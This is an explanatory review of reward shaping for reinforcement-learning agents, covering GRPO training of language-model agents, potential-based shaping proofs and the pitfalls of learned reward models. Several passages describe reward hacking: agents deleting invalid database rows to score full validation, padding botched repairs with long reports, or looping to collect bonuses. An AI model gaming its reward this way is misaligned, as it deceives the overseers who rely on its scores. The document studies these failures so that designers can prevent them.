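# Reward shaping for AI agents: what learned and intermediate rewards do in training, and what remains unsolved

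## What reward shaping is and how agents are trained with it

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a reinforcement learning task whose own reward comes late or rarely. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards based on how well it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This works badly when rewards are rare. For example, a chess program that gets a score only at the end of an eighty-move game has almost no evidence of which moves were good. A designer could shape its reward by adding a few points for each captured piece.

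In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only turns toward the cupboard, then only steps nearer to it, and finally only the touch. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the first printed use of the word "shaping" to that article, and psychologists still use the word to mean reinforcing successive approximations to a target behavior.

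Researchers had applied the idea to machines by the 1990s. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues list several early projects, including one that turned an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot. Much of the current work concerns language models that work through tasks in many steps, using tools to run commands, search the web or edit files. The extra reward was once a formula written by a person, but now a second trained model often supplies it.

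### An agent, a task and a reward

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on a task like repairing a broken data pipeline, the chain of programs that copies a shop's records into a database. The agent receives six months of retail files with defects such as duplicate or missing records, and has to build a clean database and two accompanying files from them. It inspects the sources, reconciles the records, loads them, checks the totals and packages the result. When it submits, a program compares its output with the correct answer, which Hu and colleagues know exactly because they generated the clean data first and then damaged it. In the simplest version of the task, the agent's only feedback is whether it passed this final check.

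The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including the files on disk, the half-built database and the settings of every program. The agent sees only what its commands print, so *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models such work as a "partially observable" process.

An action is whatever the agent does next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts a whole turn as one action when the model works with an environment. A turn is everything the model writes before the environment replies, such as a command that lists duplicate order numbers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts each token, the word fragment that a language model emits one at a time. The turn is the natural unit for asking which decision was a mistake, but training changes the probabilities of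 individual tokens.

The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has seen so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the first command until the agent submits its work or runs out of turns or tokens.

Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards after each turn. The return of the rollout is

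G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a repair takes 40 turns and pays 1 at the end. With γ = 0.99 the return is 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, so a quicker repair would earn more; with γ = 1 the return is 1 however long the repair takes. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which is mathematically harmless because every rollout ends.

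A reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every turn, and agents often go many turns without one. According to Zhang, a typical rollout lasts 10 to more than 100 turns, routinely runs to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and is scored only once, at the end. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns. If an attempt fails, a wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct commands after it. The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of determining how much credit or blame each action deserves.

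A dense reward pays out on many turns. The usual way to get one is to keep the task's own reward R and add a term F:

R′ = R + F

F can depend on the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For the pipeline, F might add 0.1 each time the agent finishes one of the five stages. Training then maximises R′, and the policy with the highest R′ is not guaranteed to be the one with the highest R. The guarantee does hold for one family of added terms, those equal to the change in a "potential function" that rates how promising each state is.

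Sparse rewards are easy to specify, whereas a dense reward requires someone to know in advance what progress looks like. Yang and colleagues point out that sparse rewards also leave room for solutions nobody foresaw, such as the famous 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play.

### From scores to a changed policy

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus, then to imitate examples of good answers, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides this last stage into training that fits the model to people's preferences and a newer kind that uses tasks whose results a program can check. Zhang's short history of the field begins with checkable mathematics problems and moves to multi-turn agents from 2024 on.

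According to Hu and colleagues, most recent pipelines for training agents use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task several times. Because a language model picks its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question; Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the convention. Each rollout i in the group of G then gets a score Rᵢ, and its advantage is

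Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. An update to the model makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantage less probable. The model then attempts the next batch of tasks, and the loop repeats.

If one of four attempts at the pipeline passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Suppose the designers then add 0.1 to the reward for each finished stage.

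| Rollout | Stages finished | R | Advantage from R | R′ | Advantage from R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes | 5 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.68 |
| B, fails at the last stage | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.17 |
| C, goes astray after inspecting the files | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.67 |
| D, achieves nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.84 |

With the added term, training penalizes the near miss B only slightly and the useless D most, whereas without it both are penalized equally. If A had also failed, the unshaped rewards would all be equal and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

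The table also shows that the method is still crude. In the basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so B's four good stages lose some probability along with its one bad stage. This evens out slowly over thousands of groups, because good commands appear more often in rollouts that score well.

Several details keep the procedure stable. The update covers only the tokens that the agent wrote. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains that the trainer masks out the environment's replies, which the policy did not choose. *DeepSeekMath* also caps the incentive to change any token's probability far in one update, and adds a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Using the group's mean reward as a baseline mainly saves memory and compute. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second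 network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a rollout will go. GRPO replaces that prediction with the mean reward of all the attempts in the group, including the rollout itself.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises. Bay and Yearick show that, for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, it gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always passes. By their formula, a point of improvement on a task with a 5 per cent pass rate counts about 2.3 times as much as a point on a task with a 50 per cent pass rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, which would give the four rollouts above advantages of +0.75 for one and −0.25 for the other three. With the division, doubling both R and F leaves every advantage unchanged, so the effect of shaping depends on the size of F relative to R.

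### Where the scores come from

The scores come from four main sources, any of which can supply the task's own reward or the added term.

A verifier is a program that checks a result. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, runs the tests that come with a piece of code, or compares a rebuilt database with the correct one. It checks consistently, but it can be built only for tasks where someone can specify what counts as correct.

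For qualities that nobody can write down, such as whether an explanation is helpful, people can still compare two outputs and choose the better. A reward model learns from such choices to give each output x a score r(x). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

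Equal scores mean even odds. If A's score is 1 higher, people choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

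A process reward model (PRM) scores individual steps. Yang and colleagues describe two sources for the step labels it is trained on. People can mark each step of a solution, or an automatic procedure can label the steps, for instance by continuing from a given step many times and counting how often the continuation succeeds. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses these step scores. It normalises the scores of all steps in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A mistake in the last stage of the pipeline therefore also lowers the advantage of earlier stages, but a mistake in the first stage no longer counts against later ones.

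The fourth source is a judge, a general-purpose language model that grades the work according to a prompt, often with a rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses one to train agents that write research reports. The judge gives each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 4, the trainer rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and their weighted average becomes the main part of the reward for GRPO. For example, if a pipeline rubric gave weight 3 to correct totals, 2 to complete records and 1 to clear documentation, an agent with scores of 4, 2 and 0 would have a weighted average of (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.67. *DEEPRUBRIC* adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and tool use.

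### When the reward is wrong

Whatever its source, the reward used in training is a proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. Yang and colleagues recount a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent kept circling a small area to collect the same bonus items and never finished the race.

This can happen because the designers chose the wrong criterion, or because a reward model learned a poor estimate of the right one. As an example of the first fault, suppose the designers of the pipeline task reward the agent for the share of database rows that pass validation. The agent can reach 100 per cent by deleting every row that fails, even though the share is measured accurately. As an example of the second, suppose people compare finished repairs and reliably prefer the careful ones, and a reward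 model learns from their choices. If the careful repairs in its training data nearly always came with a long report, the model may have learned to score length, and an agent can then earn a high reward by attaching a long report to a botched repair. Yang and colleagues describe a general form of this second problem, in which a reward model returns a single number with no indication of its uncertainty, so a policy can exploit regions where the model is confident but wrong.

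These two problems need different remedies. Fresh data can help a badly learned reward, and *DeepSeekMath* tried continuing to train the reward model on the policy's newest outputs, mixed with 10 per cent of older data. More data cannot fix the rule about valid rows. A judge with a rubric can go wrong in both ways, since the rubric may list the wrong criteria and the judge may misapply the right ones.

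Yang and colleagues argue that shaping and hacking are coupled, because each added reward term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but a badly chosen sparse reward can still be hacked. The agent that deletes rows would do just as well if the designers validated the database only once, at the end.

Evidence on when added rewards help or harm comes from proofs, controlled experiments and observations of released models. A proof can show that a particular F leaves the best policy unchanged in every task that meets the proof's assumptions, but a real agent may never get close to that policy. In controlled experiments, researchers train the same agent with and without the added reward, in games, on robots or on tasks like the pipeline. The results apply most directly to the models and tasks tested. Observations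 of released models cover training at full scale, but usually without the comparison run needed to isolate the effect of any one reward.

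## Theory: which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. The boat-race agent mentioned earlier found the same kind of loop.

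A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a family of added rewards that cannot make such a loop worthwhile. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state s a number, usually higher for more promising states. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

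F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the task uses. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent that bonus. The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa. It holds for any Φ, including a badly chosen one.

### A three-state example

In a simple example, a task has states A, B and C. The agent starts in A and can only go from there to B. From B it can return to A or go on to C, where the task ends. The step from B to C gives a reward of 1, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy goes straight to C and has a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once.

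Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time the agent arrives at B, to encourage it to go there. Finishing is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Going back and forth between A and B forever is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63, so the best policy never finishes.

The designer can instead express the same preference as a potential, with Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0. Arriving in B then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 0.5, whichever way the agent goes.

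| | Task reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for entering B | Potential of 0.5 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Step B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Step B to C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return for finishing at once | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return for looping for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The return for a lap is zero because the 0.5 penalty for leaving B comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.45.

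### Why it works

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a rollout that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent can't change that. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping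 is also nearly optimal without it.

The same sum shows what happens to single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Starting the sum at s instead of s₀ gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value with shaping. In the example, an agent in B can finish, which is worth 1, or go back to A and then finish, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With shaping these values become 0.5 and 0.31. Both have dropped by Φ(B), so finishing is still better by 0.19.

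Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, derives this for the optimal policy from the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

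Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal value function of the shaped task.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. So for any F outside the family, unless it merely rescales the task's reward, there is some task in which adding F leads the agent to a suboptimal policy, though F may do no harm in a particular task.

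For example, if the plain bonus for entering B is b instead of 0.5, looping is worth b/0.19 and finishing is worth b + 0.9, so finishing remains best as long as b is below about 0.21. But the designer has to know the task to calculate this limit, which falls to about 0.02 when γ = 0.99.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. The theorem also implies that when we learn a reward from optimal behaviour alone, we cannot distinguish it from its shaped versions.

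### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any Φ but does not identify which one helps. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V\*, the best return obtainable from each state. In the example, V\*(A) = 0.9, V\*(B) = 1 and V\*(C) = 0. With these potentials, the steps from A to B and from B to C both give a reward of exactly 0, while the step from B back to A gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove the general result in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*. Under Φ = V\*, optimal actions have an expected immediate reward of zero and all others have a negative one. The agent could then recognise a mistake without waiting to see how the task turns out.

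Designers don't know V\* before the task is solved, so they approximate it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid in which each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated V\* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected.

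A count of subgoals reached depends on the agent's history, which its current position may not reveal. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a potential can depend on the history of visited states without changing the best policy, because the same terms cancel. They also tried a simpler potential that was high only at subgoal states, but it worked poorly. With that potential, the agent loses the bonus as soon as it leaves a subgoal, whereas a count keeps its value until the end. The progress potential that Hu and colleagues use in *TEV* also measures how much of the task is done.

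*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for an agent that learns a table of Q-values, as many classical methods do, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. If one learner receives the shaping reward, another starts with the adjusted Q-values, and both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values behaves identically in both learners. Shaping thus gives such a learner a set of initial guesses, which help if they are good and have to be unlearned if they are bad.

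### Endings, changes over time and actions

The proof holds only if the potential is zero wherever a task ends. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits this condition to Grześ (2017), who showed that breaking it changes what the agent learns. Suppose the example has a second exit from B, to a dead end D that gives no reward, and Φ(D) is set to 2. The return for ending in D is then 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, compared with 0.9 for ending in C. Learned potentials need particular care because ordinary training doesn't force them to be zero at final states.

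Potentials may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the guarantee survives if the added reward is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives in s′. On the next step the agent must leave s′ under Φₖ₊₁ too, so that the two terms cancel. If it received credit for arriving in B at a potential of 0.5 and then paid for leaving at a revised 0.8, the missing 0.3 would be a real penalty for having visited B.

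This matters for algorithms that store old experience and train on it again. Bahrpeyma points out that the proof fails if only the arrival term is recomputed with a newer potential. Recomputing both terms with the newest potential is safe at that moment, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after each revision of the potential. Bahrpeyma also cautions against claiming invariance in the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own changing value estimates. The argument then applies to a larger process that includes the learner.

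Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) further extended potential-based shaping by letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that a designer can recommend particular moves. The shaped value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted can differ between actions. Suppose the designer recommends finishing and sets Φ(B, finish) = 0.5 and Φ(B, return) = 0. The value of finishing drops from 1 to 0.5 while the value of returning stays at 0.81, so an agent that picks the highest value wrongly chooses to return. To recover the best policy, it must add Φ(s, a) back to each value before choosing.

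### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say "reward moves to the right" than to write down a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such advice R† automatically. Alongside its ordinary values, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a) whose reward is the negative of the advice. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

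Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The added reward therefore has the potential-based form and also equals the advice. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded moves right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time, as it discovered a profitable loop. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

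Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent would not even need to add the potential back when choosing actions, provided that Φ started at zero. Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this was wrong. The original proof summed the shaping rewards from the first step of training and found an offset of Φ₀(s, a), which is zero. But when the agent chooses an action at a later time t, its values are offset by the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions. The flaw is also visible in the rearranged equation. If the added reward equals the advice, the agent is learning the values of the task plus the raw advice, which can change the best policy just as a plain bonus can.

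Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with bad advice, which rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back fixed that, but an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good. Consistently positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero. The correction uses the latest and lowest values of Φ, while the rewards already given reflect earlier ones, so together they discourage the recommended moves.

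Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice instead of changing the reward, and reduces this bias to zero over training. PIES found the shortest route on the small grid despite the bad advice, and with good advice it sped up learning on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned how long the advice lasted, and PIES worked best when the bias was reduced slowly for good advice and quickly for bad advice. Someone using PIES on a new task would not know in advance whether the advice was good.

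### Bonuses that do not fit the form

Exploration bonuses, a harder case, reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. They are useful when the task's own reward is so rare that the agent might never find it. Such a bonus depends on everything the agent has seen in training, and it can distract the agent into lingering wherever the environment keeps producing random novelty.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several remedies on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The agent trained with potential-based intrinsic motivation, which gives bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the end, never scored a point. To cancel a bonus given N − 1 steps earlier, a deduction must be 1/γᴺ⁻¹ times as large, which is about 23,000 times for γ = 0.99 and a thousand steps. Generalized reward matching,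 which here subtracted each bonus one step later, did significantly worse than the unmodified bonus. PIES did well at first, but declined as its bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions and changes the bonus only when it would reverse a comparison based on the task reward. It keeps separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return. For each action, it computes Ω, the amount by which the action's combined value falls below the average for the current policy. If the action is worse than average on task reward alone but Ω is not positive, ADOPS lowers the bonus until Ω is positive. If the action is at least average on task reward but Ω is positive, ADOPS raises the bonus until Ω is no longer positive.

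This is compatible with the converse proved in 1999, because ADOPS uses information about the particular task. Using that information also makes the method somewhat circular, since the agent must already know roughly how good its actions are to tell whether the bonus is misleading. The proof for ADOPS assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when a small change would be clearly better. Because the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tried a variant that phases the correction in gradually. It performed best overall and was the only method they report as significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

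Another approach enlarges the state instead. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues, who define the potential over the agent's whole history of interaction, which includes what it has had the chance to learn. They prove that in ordinary reinforcement learning, if such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, its distorting effect eventually becomes arbitrarily small.

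### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem compares finished policies, not how quickly an agent finds a good one, and a poor potential can slow the agent down. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. Bahrpeyma finds only partial results on when shaping helps. One of them, by Laud and DeJong (2003), shows that when few decisions separate an action from an informative reward, learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole task.

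Even with a perfect potential, learning can be slow if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used Φ = V\* on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent converged quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. If the initial values are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can tell which is best. If they are too low, it tends to repeat whichever mediocre action it tried first.

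Preserving the optimal policy does not guarantee good behaviour after limited training either. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can improve learning, although in theory it does not change the ranking of policies. But with γ = 0.99, lowering all non-final potentials by 10 adds 0.1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 10 to the reward for any step that ends the task. The discounted total of these additions is the same for every rollout, but an agent early in training may learn to end the task as soon as possible. In Montezuma's Revenge, three methods designed to preserve the optimal policy performed worse than a bonus without that guarantee.

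Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for the task reward even when that reward is the wrong one. If a pipeline agent is rewarded for the share of its rows that are valid, deleting the invalid rows remains optimal after shaping, and a good potential may help the agent learn to do so sooner. The theorem doesn't cover reward models that replace the task reward, as is common when training on human preferences, because it applies only to terms added to the task reward.

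### Checking the assumptions for language models

With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the formula becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the proof requires that every rollout ends and that the final potential is zero. Setting γ to 1 also avoids a problem that Müller and Kudenko describe, in which a small increase in potential gets a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 10, this happens to any increase of less than about 0.1. But the γ in F has to match the γ used in training. In the three-state example, with a potential of 3 at B, using the undiscounted formula while training with γ = 0.9 makes looping worth about 1.58 and finishing only 1.2.

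Plain bonuses are riskier without discounting. If the three-state task had a limit of 40 steps, γ were 1, and entering B earned a bonus of 0.5, the best policy would enter B 20 times and finish on the last possible step, for a return of 11 instead of 1.5. A language-model agent with a similar bonus could earn more reward by padding its work until just before the limit.

Many rollouts end because the agent runs out of turns or tokens. Müller and Kudenko state that the potential must be zero at such cut-offs too. If it isn't, the agent keeps its last potential as extra reward for being in a promising position when time runs out. Setting it to zero cancels the accumulated bonus with one large negative reward on the last turn, even if that turn was sensible.

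Group normalisation can cancel the shaping. Suppose basic GRPO scores each rollout by the sum of its rewards, γ is 1 and the final potential is zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to every score. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the group's mean shifts by the same amount and its standard deviation does not change. The advantages are therefore the same as without shaping, and the agent still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

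The bonus of 0.1 per finished stage in the earlier pipeline example changed the advantages because it was not subtracted at the end, so the theorem does not cover it. A policy that always passes would still be the best, but the bonus can change the ranking of policies that sometimes fail. Suppose one policy passes half the time and otherwise finishes no stages, while another passes 40 per cent of the time and otherwise finishes four. The first is better at the task, but with the bonus it scores 0.75 on average and the second scores 0.84.

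A true potential can affect training when each turn gets its own return, counted from that turn onwards. The shaping rewards from a state s to the end add up to −Φ(s). In the near miss that finished four stages and then failed, the first turn has a return of 0 and the turns after the fourth stage have −0.4, so training penalizes the end of the rollout more. Φ(s) doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, and it makes the updates less noisy if Φ predicts success well.

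Other ways of handling step rewards break the cancellation. If training credits each turn only with its own immediate reward, a turn that raises the potential Φ isn't credited with the later rewards that would cancel the gain, so the agent learns to raise Φ regardless of the outcome. If the trainer subtracts the group's average step reward from every step and then adds up the remaining steps, the result depends on how many steps remain, so the normalisation favours shorter or longer rollouts.

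When a language model supplies the potential by grading how promising each state looks, it may give the same state different grades. The trainer should therefore grade each state once and use that number in both the reward for entering the state and the reward for leaving it. The terms then cancel even if the grade is inaccurate.

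## Theory: what can go wrong when the reward is learned

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies of the task's own reward, even if that reward is wrong. Designers often have to learn the task's reward from demonstrations or people's comparisons, and theory gives several reasons why the policy that scores best on a learned reward may not be the one people want.

### Rewards that fit the same data

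In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data. A reward is only partially identifiable if other rewards would produce exactly the same data. This is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy.

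Many different reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations by an optimal agent. In the earlier task with states A, B and C, an expert who always goes straight from A through B to C would act the same way whether the reward for finishing is 1 or 100. If it is 1, the expert would also act the same way whether entering B earns nothing or a bonus of 0.2. Demonstrations by an imperfect expert narrow down the reward further if the expert is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, but they still cannot show whether the reward includes potential-based shaping.

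Comparisons can be more informative. Suppose people compare pieces of behaviour of any length, including single steps, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward of every step possible in the environment. If people compare only complete rollouts, their choices don't reveal potential-based shaping when all starting states have the same potential, because the shaping then changes every return by the same amount.

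People's mistakes help in learning a reward from their choices, because the share of people who choose the worse option shows how far apart the two options are. Error-free choices show only the order, which is not enough for an agent in an unpredictable environment. Such an agent has to make choices like the one between Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z, and it cannot work out which is better just from knowing that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z.

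Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent finds the optimal policy and stays in the environment where the data came from, but it can matter if the environment changes. Suppose the learned reward in the three-state task includes the bonus of 0.2 for entering B. Finishing at once is then worth 1.1 and looping forever about 1.05, so the agent finishes. Now suppose that in a new environment, the step from B to C succeeds only half the time and otherwise ends the task with no further reward. Trying to finish is still the better choice, with a true expected return of 0.45 against 0 for looping. But under the learned reward, trying to finish is worth 0.65 and looping is still worth about 1.05, so the agent loops.

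Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove the stronger, general result that when an action's outcome probabilities change, demonstrations from the old environment place no constraint on the learned reward for that action. This is because demonstrations reveal at most the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes. Suppose a command leads to outcome X half the time and to outcome Y the other half, with an average reward of 1. A reward of 1 for each outcome fits, but so does −12.75 for X and 14.75 for Y. If X occurs 90 per cent of the time in a new environment, the first pair still averages 1, while the second averages −10. Other pairs that fit the demonstrations would give any other average.

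This result requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action, so a learner that considers only rewards for states and actions avoids it. A learner that favours simple rewards would also be unlikely to choose −12.75 and 14.75, although the data don't rule them out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the learner's model predicts, so real reward learning has further sources of error.

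### How a small average error can hide a large loss

A reward model trained on limited data will be wrong about some actions. Even if its average error on that data is low, optimizing it can lead to a policy with high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes a single choice. In the reward model's data, 0.1 per cent of the actions are of a rare kind worth 0. Half of the rest are good actions, worth 1, and half are useless, worth 0. The model scores all the common actions exactly but gives the rare action 10, so its average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Yet a policy optimised against this model always takes the rare action and earns a true reward of 0. The same would happen if the model overrated the rare action by slightly more than 1, which would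 make its average error about 0.001.

During training, the policy samples such an action by chance. If it initially chooses actions as often as they appear in the data, and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, the rare action appears in about one in 125 groups. It scores far higher than the other seven attempts in its group, so the update makes it more likely.

Fluri and colleagues measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution D safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is relative to the range of the true reward. They prove that if D includes every action in every state, it is safe for a small enough ε. It suffices that

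ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L

where J is the expected return of a policy, R the true reward, and min D the share of the data that covers the rarest combination of state and action. No condition of this form could be looser by more than a factor of √2.

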